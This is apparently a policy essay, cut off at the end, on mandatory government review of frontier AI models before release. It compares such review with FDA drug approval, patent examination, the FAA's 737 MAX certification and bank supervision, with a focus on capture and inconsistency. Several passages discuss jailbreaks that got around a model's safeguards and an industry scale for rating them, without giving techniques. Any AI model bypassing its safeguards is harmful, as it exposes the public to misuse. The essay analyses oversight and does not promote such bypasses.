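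The FDA expected to spend $680 million on new drug reviews in 2008, and it receives 100 to 150 applications a year. That is $4.5 million to $6.8 million per application, around ten times as much, even before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough, because some of the FDA's money probably went to reviewing changes to existing drugs. But drug companies run the trials themselves, while CAISI has to do much of its own testing and also writes standards and studies foreign models.

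If half of those 40 people tested models full time, they would have about 2,100 working hours for each model. A patent examiner gets far less time for each application, but testers inside and outside Anthropic spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a way around some of them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money. A company gains little from waiting for a review if the reviewer is too small to find anything.

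CAISI would share the work with other agencies. The June 2026 executive order puts the NSA and other security agencies in charge of testing for hacking ability, and the NSA has far more people and money than CAISI. The $10 million figure therefore understates the federal government's capacity to test for hacking ability. It may be more accurate for dangers the order doesn't cover, such as help with biological weapons.

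The 30-day window creates a different problem. A drug remains unapproved when an FDA deadline passes, but under the executive order the developer can go ahead after 30 days even if testing is unfinished. If Congress made the review compulsory but kept this default, reviewers would, like patent examiners, have to find a reason to refuse before time ran out. American drug law worked much the same way before 1962. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market partly because she could call the application incomplete and restart the review period, which the executive order doesn't allow.

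Outsiders would have trouble noticing if the review became careless. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman could study patent examiners using the Patent Office's public records of applications, but nobody could study these reviews the same way because the government doesn't publish the results.

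Because developers release models so often, and many are updates of earlier ones, an agency might be tempted to approve a new model for its similarity to one already approved. Suppose the agency waived the full review for any model that scored no more than 10% above its predecessor on a hacking test. A company that released a model every 56 days would release about 13 more in two years. If each one scored 10% higher than the last, the final model would score about 3.5 times as high as the one the agency had fully reviewed. The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had a full review.

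A model can differ greatly from the one just before it. A reviewer who treated GPT-6 Astra as a modest update of GPT-5.6 would have missed the most important thing about it, its "critical" hacking rating. Two versions of the same model can also carry very different risks, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, so a test of how closely models resemble each other would have to compare their safeguards too.

Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models already on sale, arguing that they could find the same software flaws. That is a good reason not to withdraw a model for a particular ability. As a general rule for approval, the comparison would have the same weakness as the 510(k) process. A new model could pass for being no worse than older ones that nobody had properly checked, since no American agency formally approved those models before they went on sale.

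The government accepted promises in place of evidence when Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 in return for Anthropic's commitments. This is less worrying than it was with Aduhelm, because a developer can see how people are using its model within days, while Biogen had nine years to report on its trial. Officials had also just shown that they could take Fable 5 offline in an afternoon. The same bargain would be much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw it if the promised evidence turns out badly. It would also be weak against secret misuse, since a developer can report only the attacks it notices.

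The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reviews were not rubber stamps, since officials held back both models. But both cases were unusual, with cabinet members involved by phone. Routine reviews of 17 models a year would depend much more on ordinary staff, who would have less power to delay a launch.

### Could a weak approval be worse than none?

A weak approval still takes companies time and money. It may also make people less careful. Customers may skip their own checks because they think the government has done them, and a company may use the approval as a defense in court.

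Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how much caution people give up. Suppose a review stops a share *c* of dangerous models. Without it, the precautions of customers, developers and others prevent a share *p* of the harm from dangerous models. With official approval, people relax, and their precautions prevent only a smaller share *q* of the harm from the models that get through. If every dangerous model would otherwise do the same amount of harm, the review makes things worse when

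(1 − *c*) × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

A very weak review needs to mislead people into relaxing their precautions only slightly to do more harm than good. If precautions would prevent 30% of the harm from released models without a review, a review that stops 20% of dangerous models does net harm only if that share falls below 12.5%. A review that stops only 5% does net harm if the share falls below about 26%.

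The law can make this problem worse, as it does with patents. Courts must presume that a patent is valid because the Patent Office granted it. Lichtman and Lemley's *Rethinking Patent Law's Presumption of Validity* calls this a mistake, because deference makes sense only if the earlier decision was probably right, and an examiner with so little time and information is often wrong. The paper argues for giving the review's results less weight, not for abolishing the review.

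The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm suggests that experienced buyers can judge the evidence behind an approval for themselves. Several large hospitals refused to give the drug, and in 2022 Medicare decided to pay for it only for patients in clinical trials. Few patients took it. But the vote by the FDA's advisers was public, so everyone could see how weak the evidence was. A bank deciding whether to use an AI model has no such information about a secret federal review.

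US courts have not treated every approval as a shield against lawsuits, which weakens the argument about lawsuits. In *Lohr*, the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a device that the FDA had cleared, since the agency had checked its similarity to an older device and not its safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked many state-law claims over a device that had gone through full approval. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a suit over the warnings on an approved drug, partly because drug law has no clause like the one that protected Medtronic. In the two device cases, then, only the thorough review protected the company. Congress could still give AI companies immunity in return for a superficial review, which would remove one of their main reasons to be careful. Executive Order 14409 offers no such immunity, though a company could tell a jury that federal testers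 had examined its model and raised no objection.

False assurance also matters less when the victims never chose the product. A hospital whose computers are attacked with the help of an AI model was probably not relying on a federal review of that model, and it needs to repair its software whether or not the model was reviewed. The bigger danger is that approval leads the developer to monitor its model less closely, or makes officials slower to act against it.

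For now, the government mostly avoids giving official assurance, because the White House insists that it doesn't grant permission to release models. Lutnick's post about approving Fable 5 came closest to such an assurance, but customers couldn't read the test results behind it.

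## Would the approver come to serve the companies?

Regulatory capture can lead an agency to approve products it should reject, even if it has enough staff and time. Capture can happen without bribery if the agency depends on a company for the facts it needs, its employees hope to work for the company later, or the industry pays for much of its budget.

All technical regulators rely to some extent on the companies they regulate, because the people who designed a product usually know it best. This does little harm if the agency can check what companies tell it and is willing to refuse approval. An agency is better described as captured when its officials know about a problem and give way to the company, or when they have handed over so much of the work that they would no longer notice one. If a company hides a danger and the agency misses it, the agency has failed but has not necessarily been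 captured.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-documented recent case. Boeing hid information from regulators, and officials also gave in to the company. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

### How Boeing came to approve most of its own work

The FAA has delegated certification work to people outside the agency for more than 50 years. The manufacturer of a new airliner writes certification plans that explain how it will show that each part of the design meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to handle itself. For the others, company employees known as authorized representatives judge the evidence on the FAA's behalf. The agency should then review their work, focusing on the riskiest parts, before it approves the design.

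The FAA used to appoint these representatives individually, and each one dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a program that authorizes companies to appoint and manage the representatives themselves. Company managers now pass the representatives' questions on to the FAA. The change saved the agency time but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach a federal official.

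Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the results for 18 months. According to their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

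The representatives depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In 2015 the FAA had already settled a group of enforcement cases in which it had found representatives acting for Boeing when they should have been acting for the FAA. Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two people in charge of the representatives would not advocate for the company.

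### Why one sensor could push the nose down

Boeing built the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It kept the basic 737, a 1960s design that sits low to the ground, so it had to mount the new, larger engines further forward and higher. In some maneuvers these engines tended to push the nose up. If the nose points too far above the oncoming air, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

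The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. This was less dangerous in the original design, because MCAS acted only when g-forces were also high and could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended the system to lower speeds, where it had to work without high g-forces, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down hard soon after takeoff. When the pilots corrected this, the software could reset and push again. The FAA's later review of the aircraft listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

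Boeing had already built a safer version for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the controls.

### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing did tell the FAA that MCAS existed. Its employees mentioned the system by name many times and sometimes called it new, and FAA staff observed the more powerful version during flight tests. But the House committee found that Boeing had left out or played down several important facts:

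- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic." Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing never told the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.
- In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, speed trim. Their notes warned that calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact." An authorized representative agreed to the plan.
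- In December 2015 a representative asked whether one faulty sensor could set MCAS off, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about repeated activations. Neither concern reached the FAA.
- On March 30, 2016, hours after Boeing managers approved the more powerful version, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the change. The committee couldn't establish whether the pilot knew either.

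Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud.

The FAA also made poor use of what it knew. Different offices learned different things about MCAS, and nobody combined what they had learned. The agency wrote 88 "issue papers" about features of the MAX that needed special attention, but none was about MCAS. It initially kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered the system, but gave Boeing authority over the first in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second because of errors, and at the same time gave Boeing the authority to approve the corrected version. The FAA approved the MAX that March.

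### The crashes and the investigations

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the stabilizer. On March 10, 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

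The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that the agency had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The reviewers suspected that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, and they noted reports of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. But they wrote that, with enough involvement from the FAA, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety."

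The House committee staff went further and blamed "regulatory capture." The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that this process did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. This is more worrying than if they had broken the rules, because better enforcement would not have fixed the problem.

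The FAA's handling of MCAS before the first crash is only moderate evidence of capture, because most of its engineers never learned of the danger and so didn't overlook it to please Boeing. The House committee has better evidence from disputes in which officials knew the facts. FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on rudder cable protection for the MAX and lightning protection for the 787. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency still let the aircraft fly, relying on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on new software.

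In an FAA survey of its safety staff, 56% of respondents from the aircraft certification service said that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One wrote that meeting Boeing felt like "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons." Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. But staff working for the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee also reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after the crashes, when both Boeing and the FAA had strong reasons to be careful.

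### How much authority Boeing has regained

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must disclose important safety information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must approve individual representatives. Representatives can now talk directly to the FAA, and company supervisors who interfere with them risk fines. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating certain decisions on critical systems.

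A company that can't persuade the regulator can still lobby the legislators who write the regulator's rules. The act set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not approve an airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing was going to miss the deadline with the MAX 7 and MAX 10, so it lobbied for an exemption. Congress lifted the deadline for both models but required other safety improvements in return.

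On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. The Board mainly blamed Boeing's training and supervision, but also criticized the FAA's oversight. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, admitted that the agency had been too hands-off.

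This failure is hard to explain for people who blame Boeing's problems on delegation. Since 2019 the FAA had issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself, so its own inspectors had passed this aircraft. Taking back that final approval did not help them find missing bolts behind a cabin wall. They would have had to watch the work in the factory, and the agency sent more inspectors there after the accident.

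Boeing has since recovered part of its authority. In 2025 the FAA renewed the company's delegation for three years. That September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA seems to have kept more of the sensitive design reviews for itself, judging by its direct role in assessing the MAX 7's flight controls and pilot warnings.

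### The case for delegation

The FAA could not easily do without company engineers. Replacing Boeing's 1,500 representatives with federal employees at $250,000 each, including overhead, would cost $375 million a year. It would also add about a fifth to the FAA's safety staff of 7,147 at the time of the survey, and Boeing is only one manufacturer. These are upper estimates, because some representatives have other duties. But even with the money, the FAA would have to hire people who know Boeing's aircraft well, and most of them work for Boeing.

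Defenders also point to a long record of safe flight. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that US airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. The FAA counted about 90 million flights in that time. Most other countries delegate certification work too.

This record supports delegation in general better than it supports the program Boeing used. Many of the aircraft that flew safely in that decade had designs the FAA approved under the older system, when it chose the representatives itself. Airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers also deserve much of the credit. The FAA approved the 787 and the MAX under the newer program, and regulators grounded both, the 787 because of battery fires.

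Delegation looks reasonable for routine work that the regulator understands. MCAS was a new function on a commercial aircraft, and Boeing stood to benefit if the FAA treated it as routine. An agency that let AI developers test their own models would have the same problem, because a developer would know before the agency did whether a new ability was routine, and would want the agency to believe that it was.

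### Do officials favor future employers?

An official who hopes for a job in the industry may avoid upsetting companies that could offer one. Patent examiners are an unusually good test of this because each makes many similar decisions, and some later join firms whose applications they reviewed. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann analyzed more than 1 million patent decisions and found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them.

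An examiner might grant a firm more patents out of admiration for its inventions rather than favoritism, and later choose to work there for the same reason. So Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms near the future employer that never hired the examiner, since an examiner who wants to move to a particular city has a reason to please several firms there. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they report that examiners extended much of the same leniency to these nearby firms. The effect was also weaker in recessions, when firms were hiring fewer examiners. The additional patents had broader claims and, judging by later citations, were of lower quality.

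Together, these results are hard to explain by admiration alone, but they don't show that officials everywhere behave this way. DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) found mostly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the laws on financial markets. They followed 336 of its lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, future job prospects seemed to make the lawyers more aggressive, although some groups showed signs of leniency.

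The two results are compatible if officials try to show the qualities their next employer wants. A law firm wants someone who can win difficult cases, so a government lawyer can impress it by being tough, whereas a firm that applies for patents gains directly from a lenient examiner. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that companies appointed 10.3% to 28.9% more former regulators after a typical large increase in the rules that applied to them. The companies may have had an innocent reason, such as needing people who understood the new rules, but they may also have wanted influence.

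Government testing of AI models would create both incentives. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw shows the skill that a developer's safety team wants. The official who decides whether to delay the model gains less by being tough, because a costly delay is unlikely to impress the developer. This problem is worse because there are so few developers. With five major companies in voluntary testing, an official who angers one of them may lose access to a large share of the best-paid jobs in the field.

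Banning moves between government and industry would have its own drawback. Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018) points out that government benefits from hiring very good people from private companies. An agency that could hire nobody from a frontier developer would have trouble finding people who had trained a frontier model, and would then depend more on the developers' explanations.

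### Do user fees buy leniency?

Drug companies' fees made FDA reviews much faster, but they also made the agency financially dependent on the companies it regulates. Fees now pay for nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. Congress has to renew the program every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry representatives. Critics argue that an agency in this position will start to treat drug companies as its customers. If the companies withdrew their support, the FDA could lose many of its reviewers.

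Defenders reply that no company can buy an approval this way. A company pays the application fee, which is more than $4 million for most new drugs, whatever the FDA decides. The agency also sets its fees each year to raise a total fixed largely by a formula in the law, so approving one more drug doesn't increase its income. The money pays for more reviewers, which should make the agency less dependent on what companies tell it.

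Safety records don't settle the dispute. Federal auditors found in 2002 that safety problems had led companies to withdraw about 3.1% of new drugs approved in the years before the fees, and about 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. Only a few drugs account for the difference. The evidence that deadlines lead to careless approvals is also disputed, and it would be weak evidence about the fees themselves, since Congress could impose the same deadlines on an agency funded entirely by taxpayers.

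The negotiations over goals are a better reason for concern than the payments. They give companies a regular chance to ask for faster reviews, while patients who would be harmed by a drug not yet approved can't take part. Patient groups do have a role, but many also want faster approvals, and some receive money from drug companies. An AI agency could use fees to hire testers and avoid this arrangement if Congress set the fees and goals without first negotiating them with developers.

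### AI testers depend on the developers

The Commerce Department's testing center already depends on developers, even though it charges them no fees. Nobody can test an unreleased model unless its developer provides access. When Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised them "a significant compute allocation" and technical staff to work with them. OpenAI also supplied experts during the review of GPT-5.6.

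This help makes the tests better. Testers can examine safeguards more easily when someone who knows how they work is present, and large tests need a lot of computing power. But a gift of computing time worth $10 million would match the center's annual budget. If testers plan their work around such gifts, a developer can put pressure on them without making a threat, by offering less next time.

AI testers with access to a model can test directly whether it will do something dangerous, which gives them an advantage over the FAA's engineers, who learned about MCAS mostly from documents and briefings. But the testers still need to know that they have the right version. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in the process and didn't update the certification plans, and an AI developer could likewise retrain a model or loosen its filters after the government has finished testing.

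In the Fable 5 case, the government also relied on Amazon for information about Anthropic. Amazon had mixed interests because it invests in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, but also develops its own. Still, the result is hard to call capture by the developers under review, since officials held back both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

Competition between developers may therefore give an AI agency a protection that the FAA lacked. No rival could study the MAX's software before it flew, but AI companies can test each other's models as soon as they go on sale, and they gain from reporting what they find. This is less useful before release, when rivals have no access. It also doesn't help when all the large developers want the same thing, such as a weak standard. And a company may exaggerate a rival's flaws to get the government to stop its product.

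The companies' shared interests matter most in setting standards. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. They propose scoring a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

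These are sensible criteria, and the government has published nothing comparable. They would also have helped Anthropic in its own dispute. The company's main defense of Fable 5 was that the technique unlocked only what weaker models can already do, and the first criterion gives such techniques a low score. If officials adopt the proposal because they have no staff to write their own, they will judge developers by a standard that developers wrote. They could still use it safely if they had people able to notice what it leaves out. For example, a low score for a single jailbreak is weak evidence of whether someone could combine it with several others.

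### Would approval keep out new companies?

A costly approval step might help large developers even if every official were honest. Lyons argues that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to comply much more easily than startups. He notes that economists were less surprised than most people when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. He also quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who said that utility companies had often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition."

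Suppose a review costs a developer $10 million in staff time, computing power and legal work. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 20% for one that earns $50 million. A 30-day wait also hurts the small company more, because it may have nothing else to sell, while the large one can keep selling its previous model.

Companies that train frontier models from scratch already need hundreds of millions of dollars or more for computing power, so a $10 million review would probably be a minor obstacle for them. The burden would fall harder on a small company that takes an open model and cheaply trains it to be much better at one thing. But if that thing is hacking, the company's small size doesn't make the model any safer.

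OpenAI's later behavior also fits poorly with the idea that it wants approval to keep out competitors. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and in June 2026 OpenAI objected to making the GPT-5.6 process permanent. In 2023 Altman may have expected a license to be easier to get than it later appeared. Anthropic does want binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. This could reflect a real concern about safety, a wish to burden its rivals, or both. Its public statements aren't enough to tell which, and it is easier to judge how a rule affects market entry than why its supporters want it.

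A threshold can remove most of the burden on small companies. Altman's 2023 proposal covered only models above a certain level of capability. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires disclosure but not approval, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold protects startups better, but it would let a small company release a dangerous model without review. A capability threshold would cover that model, but someone has to test models near the threshold to see whether they exceed it. If the government paid for this test, it would delay a startup with a harmless model by little more than a few days.

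Lyons would rather leave the first judgment to the developers. He points out that nobody forced Anthropic to hold back its first Mythos model, and he expects reputation, commercial interest and lawsuits to encourage similar care elsewhere. Supporters of approval can answer that this is a more complete form of capture, because the companies would make every decision that a captured agency might make for them. Boeing had all the incentives Lyons lists, yet it told its engineers to avoid changes that might require more pilot training, and the MAX crashes later cost it some $20 billion.

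Boeing had a regulator, though, so the MAX is evidence against weak oversight as much as against self-policing. Self-policing also differs from capture in that companies that police themselves can release what they like but can't use the law to stop a competitor. A captured agency can do that for them, and can tell the public that their products are safe. This makes a captured approver worse than no approver for new companies, and possibly for customers who trust its decisions. But for people who might be harmed by an attack using a dangerous model, even an agency that leans toward the industry could be better than none, if it sometimes stops a release that the developer would have gone ahead with.

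## Would similar models get different answers?

Even an honest agency with plenty of staff could make different decisions about similar models. One reviewer may be stricter than another. A second agency may read the same rules differently, and the standard may change between releases.

Some differences between approval decisions are justified. Officials could reasonably treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differently, because Fable had stronger safeguards and Mythos had known users. A hacking ability that was dangerous in January may add little risk in December if by then anyone can download a model that has it. A difference is a fault when nothing about the models, their users or the available defenses explains it, and another reviewer would have decided differently.

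Inconsistency does harm even if the overall approval rate stays the same. In the earlier example of 100 models, 5 of them dangerous, the agency that held only the flagged models approved 86.5% of all models, and its errors did 97.5 units of harm. Suppose instead that one reviewer refuses every model, another approves every model, and 86.5% of the models are randomly assigned to the lenient reviewer. The errors would then do about 280 units of harm, because approval would depend on the reviewer instead of the test.

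### The luck of the reviewer

Patent applicants can't choose their examiner, and their chances depend on which one they get. In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012), Lemley and Sampat compared 2,797 US examiners, using the same January 2001 applications as in their study of rubber-stamping. Within the same technical field, examiners with at least eight years' experience had a grant rate 11 percentage points higher than those with less than two. When experienced examiners granted a patent, they were also 13 percentage points more likely to have done so without a single rejection.

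In interviews with about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors, Lemley and Sampat learned that most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, so experienced examiners probably weren't getting easier cases. They also looked at applications that companies had filed in both the US and Europe. New and experienced US examiners were about equally likely to grant the ones that European examiners granted, but the experienced examiners granted more of the ones that European examiners rejected. This suggests that the experienced examiners were too lenient, although European examiners make mistakes too.

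Grant rates still vary widely between patent examiners. Patent Bots' *Patent Examiner Statistics* puts the average examiner's grant rate after three years at 77%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Some of that variation comes from differences between technologies, which these figures don't adjust for.

Bank examiners disagree as well. US supervisors score each bank on six components, such as capital, earnings and management, and then give it an overall safety rating from 1 (the best) to 5. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) studied banks whose lead examiners rotated. It estimated that at each examination, a healthy bank that should get a 2 has a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse because of who examines it. A 3 counts as unsatisfactory and brings much closer supervision. The same bank has a 5% chance of getting a 1, which brings less supervision than it needs.

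Much of the disagreement came from how examiners weighed the six scores. They gave about half the weight to the quality of a bank's management, which is largely a matter of opinion, and they differed over how much the more objective scores should count. Two examiners could therefore agree on every component and still disagree on the overall rating. Reviewers of AI models could just as easily agree on exactly what a jailbreak lets a user do but disagree on whether it justifies holding back the model.

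Banks also seemed to hold more capital and lend less in states where examiners' ratings were hard to predict, in case they were assigned a tough examiner. An AI developer facing unpredictable examiners might add more filters than its model needs, or leave out useful features. Some extra caution could be welcome in a risky industry, but the developer would have to guess where to apply it.

Examiners predicted trouble at banks better than a simple formula did, and Agarwal, Morais and colleagues don't recommend removing human judgment. Moderate limits on the examiners' discretion could make the ratings both less noisy and more informative.

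### Different agencies with the same rules

The best evidence on differences between agencies also comes from banking, where the law created something close to an experiment. Since the mid-1990s, many healthy banks with state charters have alternated between state and federal examinations at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. The bank doesn't choose which agency comes, and neither agency can wait until the bank looks weak. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal agencies gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

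Federal supervisors were tougher. They made 62% of the downgrades, while state supervisors made more of the upgrades. The gap appeared in all six components of the rating and was largest for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Lucca worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of one of the agencies compared, but the fixed schedule leaves little room for a biased choice of banks.

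Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues doubt that this arrangement is a useful division of labor, with friendly state examiners learning things that tough federal ones wouldn't. Their reason is that state examiners often reversed the federal downgrades. States that were more lenient than the federal agencies also had higher bank failure rates, which suggests that the leniency delayed banks in fixing their problems.

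They found no support for the idea that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. State agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff, and they cared more about the local economy. The gap between the agencies widened when local conditions were bad, so a bank's rating could depend on the year as well as the examiner, even under the same written rules. Reviewers of AI models might likewise become more lenient whenever Chinese developers seemed to be catching up.

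Agencies with overlapping authority can also hinder each other. Washington Mutual, a bank with $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008 after two federal agencies had disagreed about how to handle it. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on the resulting delay.

The evidence on aircraft certification is much weaker. For *Aviation Safety* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed 13 officials from aviation companies and industry groups. Ten said they or their members had received different FAA decisions on similar submissions. An expert panel ranked inconsistent interpretation as the worst problem in the FAA's approval of airlines and repair stations, and the second worst in its approval of aircraft and parts. But nobody had measured how common inconsistent decisions were, and companies have more reason to remember a strict decision than a lenient one.

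Industry officials traced the problem to rules that set a result and let the company choose how to reach it. Such rules allow for new technology, but FAA staff must judge whether an unfamiliar method is good enough. AI regulation would probably need similar rules, since a rule that named particular safeguards could be out of date within months.

The FAA has tried to deal with the complaints. An advisory committee, the Consistency of Regulatory Interpretation ARC, recommended a single master source of guidance and a board to hear about conflicting interpretations. The agency now has such a board, and both staff and companies can report problems to it, according to the FAA's *Regulatory Consistency Communication Board (RCCB)* page. But complaints alone can't show how often similar applications get different answers. GAO had already criticized the FAA in 2010 for having no way to tell whether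 its efforts were working.

### Why drug regulators usually agree

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) review drugs independently and usually reach the same answer. Officials from both compared their decisions on 107 applications for new medicines between 2014 and 2016. According to a summary co-written by Paquet, the agencies agreed at first in 91% of cases, and in 98% after companies resubmitted some applications and asked for others to be re-examined. *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that their final decisions differed on only two drugs, both of which Europe approved.

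These percentages slightly overstate how consistent the agencies are, because two agencies that each approved 90% of applications by drawing lots would still agree 82% of the time. The reasons behind the decisions are better evidence of consistency. Reviewers at both agencies raised very similar scientific questions. In most cases where the FDA approved a drug on the second attempt, the company had supplied data that the EMA already had the first time. The agencies had seen different evidence, so their different answers weren't necessarily inconsistent.

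The FDA and the EMA sometimes disagree about the same trial. The FDA approved Endari, a treatment for sickle cell disease, because it concluded that patients who took the drug made fewer hospital visits for sickle cell crises. The EMA's committee decided that the main study didn't show this.

Agreement seems to be lower when the evidence is still thin. *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) followed 36 cancer treatments that the FDA approved through its accelerated route between 2019 and 2023, before any other agency had approved them. Most of these approvals relied on small trials with no comparison group. By January 2025, Europe had approved 28 of the treatments, Australia 20 and Japan 15. Companies may never have submitted some of the others for approval, so the gap may overstate the disagreement. Even when European reviewers relied on the same trial as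 the FDA, they often used later results from it.

Regulators can also give the same answer at different times. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found that the agencies mostly agreed, but European patients typically waited about a year longer. For an AI model, a year's delay would matter more than whether it was eventually approved.

The EMA gives much of the credit to cooperation with the FDA since 2003. The agencies have joint working groups and can advise a company together while it is still planning its trials. Both publish the reasons for their decisions, so each can see what standard the other applied. The EMA has an interest in this explanation, and the study did not test it. But GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022) found that American and European procedures for approving new airliners were also largely alike, partly because of an agreement signed in 2008.

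Written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal can't fully explain drug reviewers' consistency, because the patent office has all three. The American and European patent offices agreed on only about 70% of the 2,140 applications that had an outcome at both. Drug reviewers also have clinical trials. The company and the agency can agree in advance on what a trial will measure, and every reviewer then works from the same results. A patent examiner has to search for the evidence alone.

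### What would clear an AI model?

AI developers have much less to go on. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, complained on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed." In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that he meant this literally, as he thought even the administration didn't know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. He wanted the government to oversee companies instead of judging their models one by one.

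Ball was about to join OpenAI, one of the two companies whose models officials were holding back, though SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* notes that he was giving his own views. His complaint was fair at the time because the classified threshold didn't exist yet, but the framework finished in August hasn't resolved it for outsiders. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

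A threshold for hacking ability would determine which models need a review, but not how good their safeguards have to be. The dispute over Fable 5 was about safeguards, and the industry's common scale for rating jailbreaks is still only a proposal. Without such a scale, one reviewer may hold back a model over a flaw that another would ignore.

The number of agencies involved could change the answer too. If each agency has a 10% chance of objecting to a safe model, and any of them can hold it, then three agencies reviewing it independently would have a 27% chance of holding it. In June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to approve GPT-5.6, but outsiders don't know how many parts that was, or whether the next model faced the same number.

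### De Mooy's five questions

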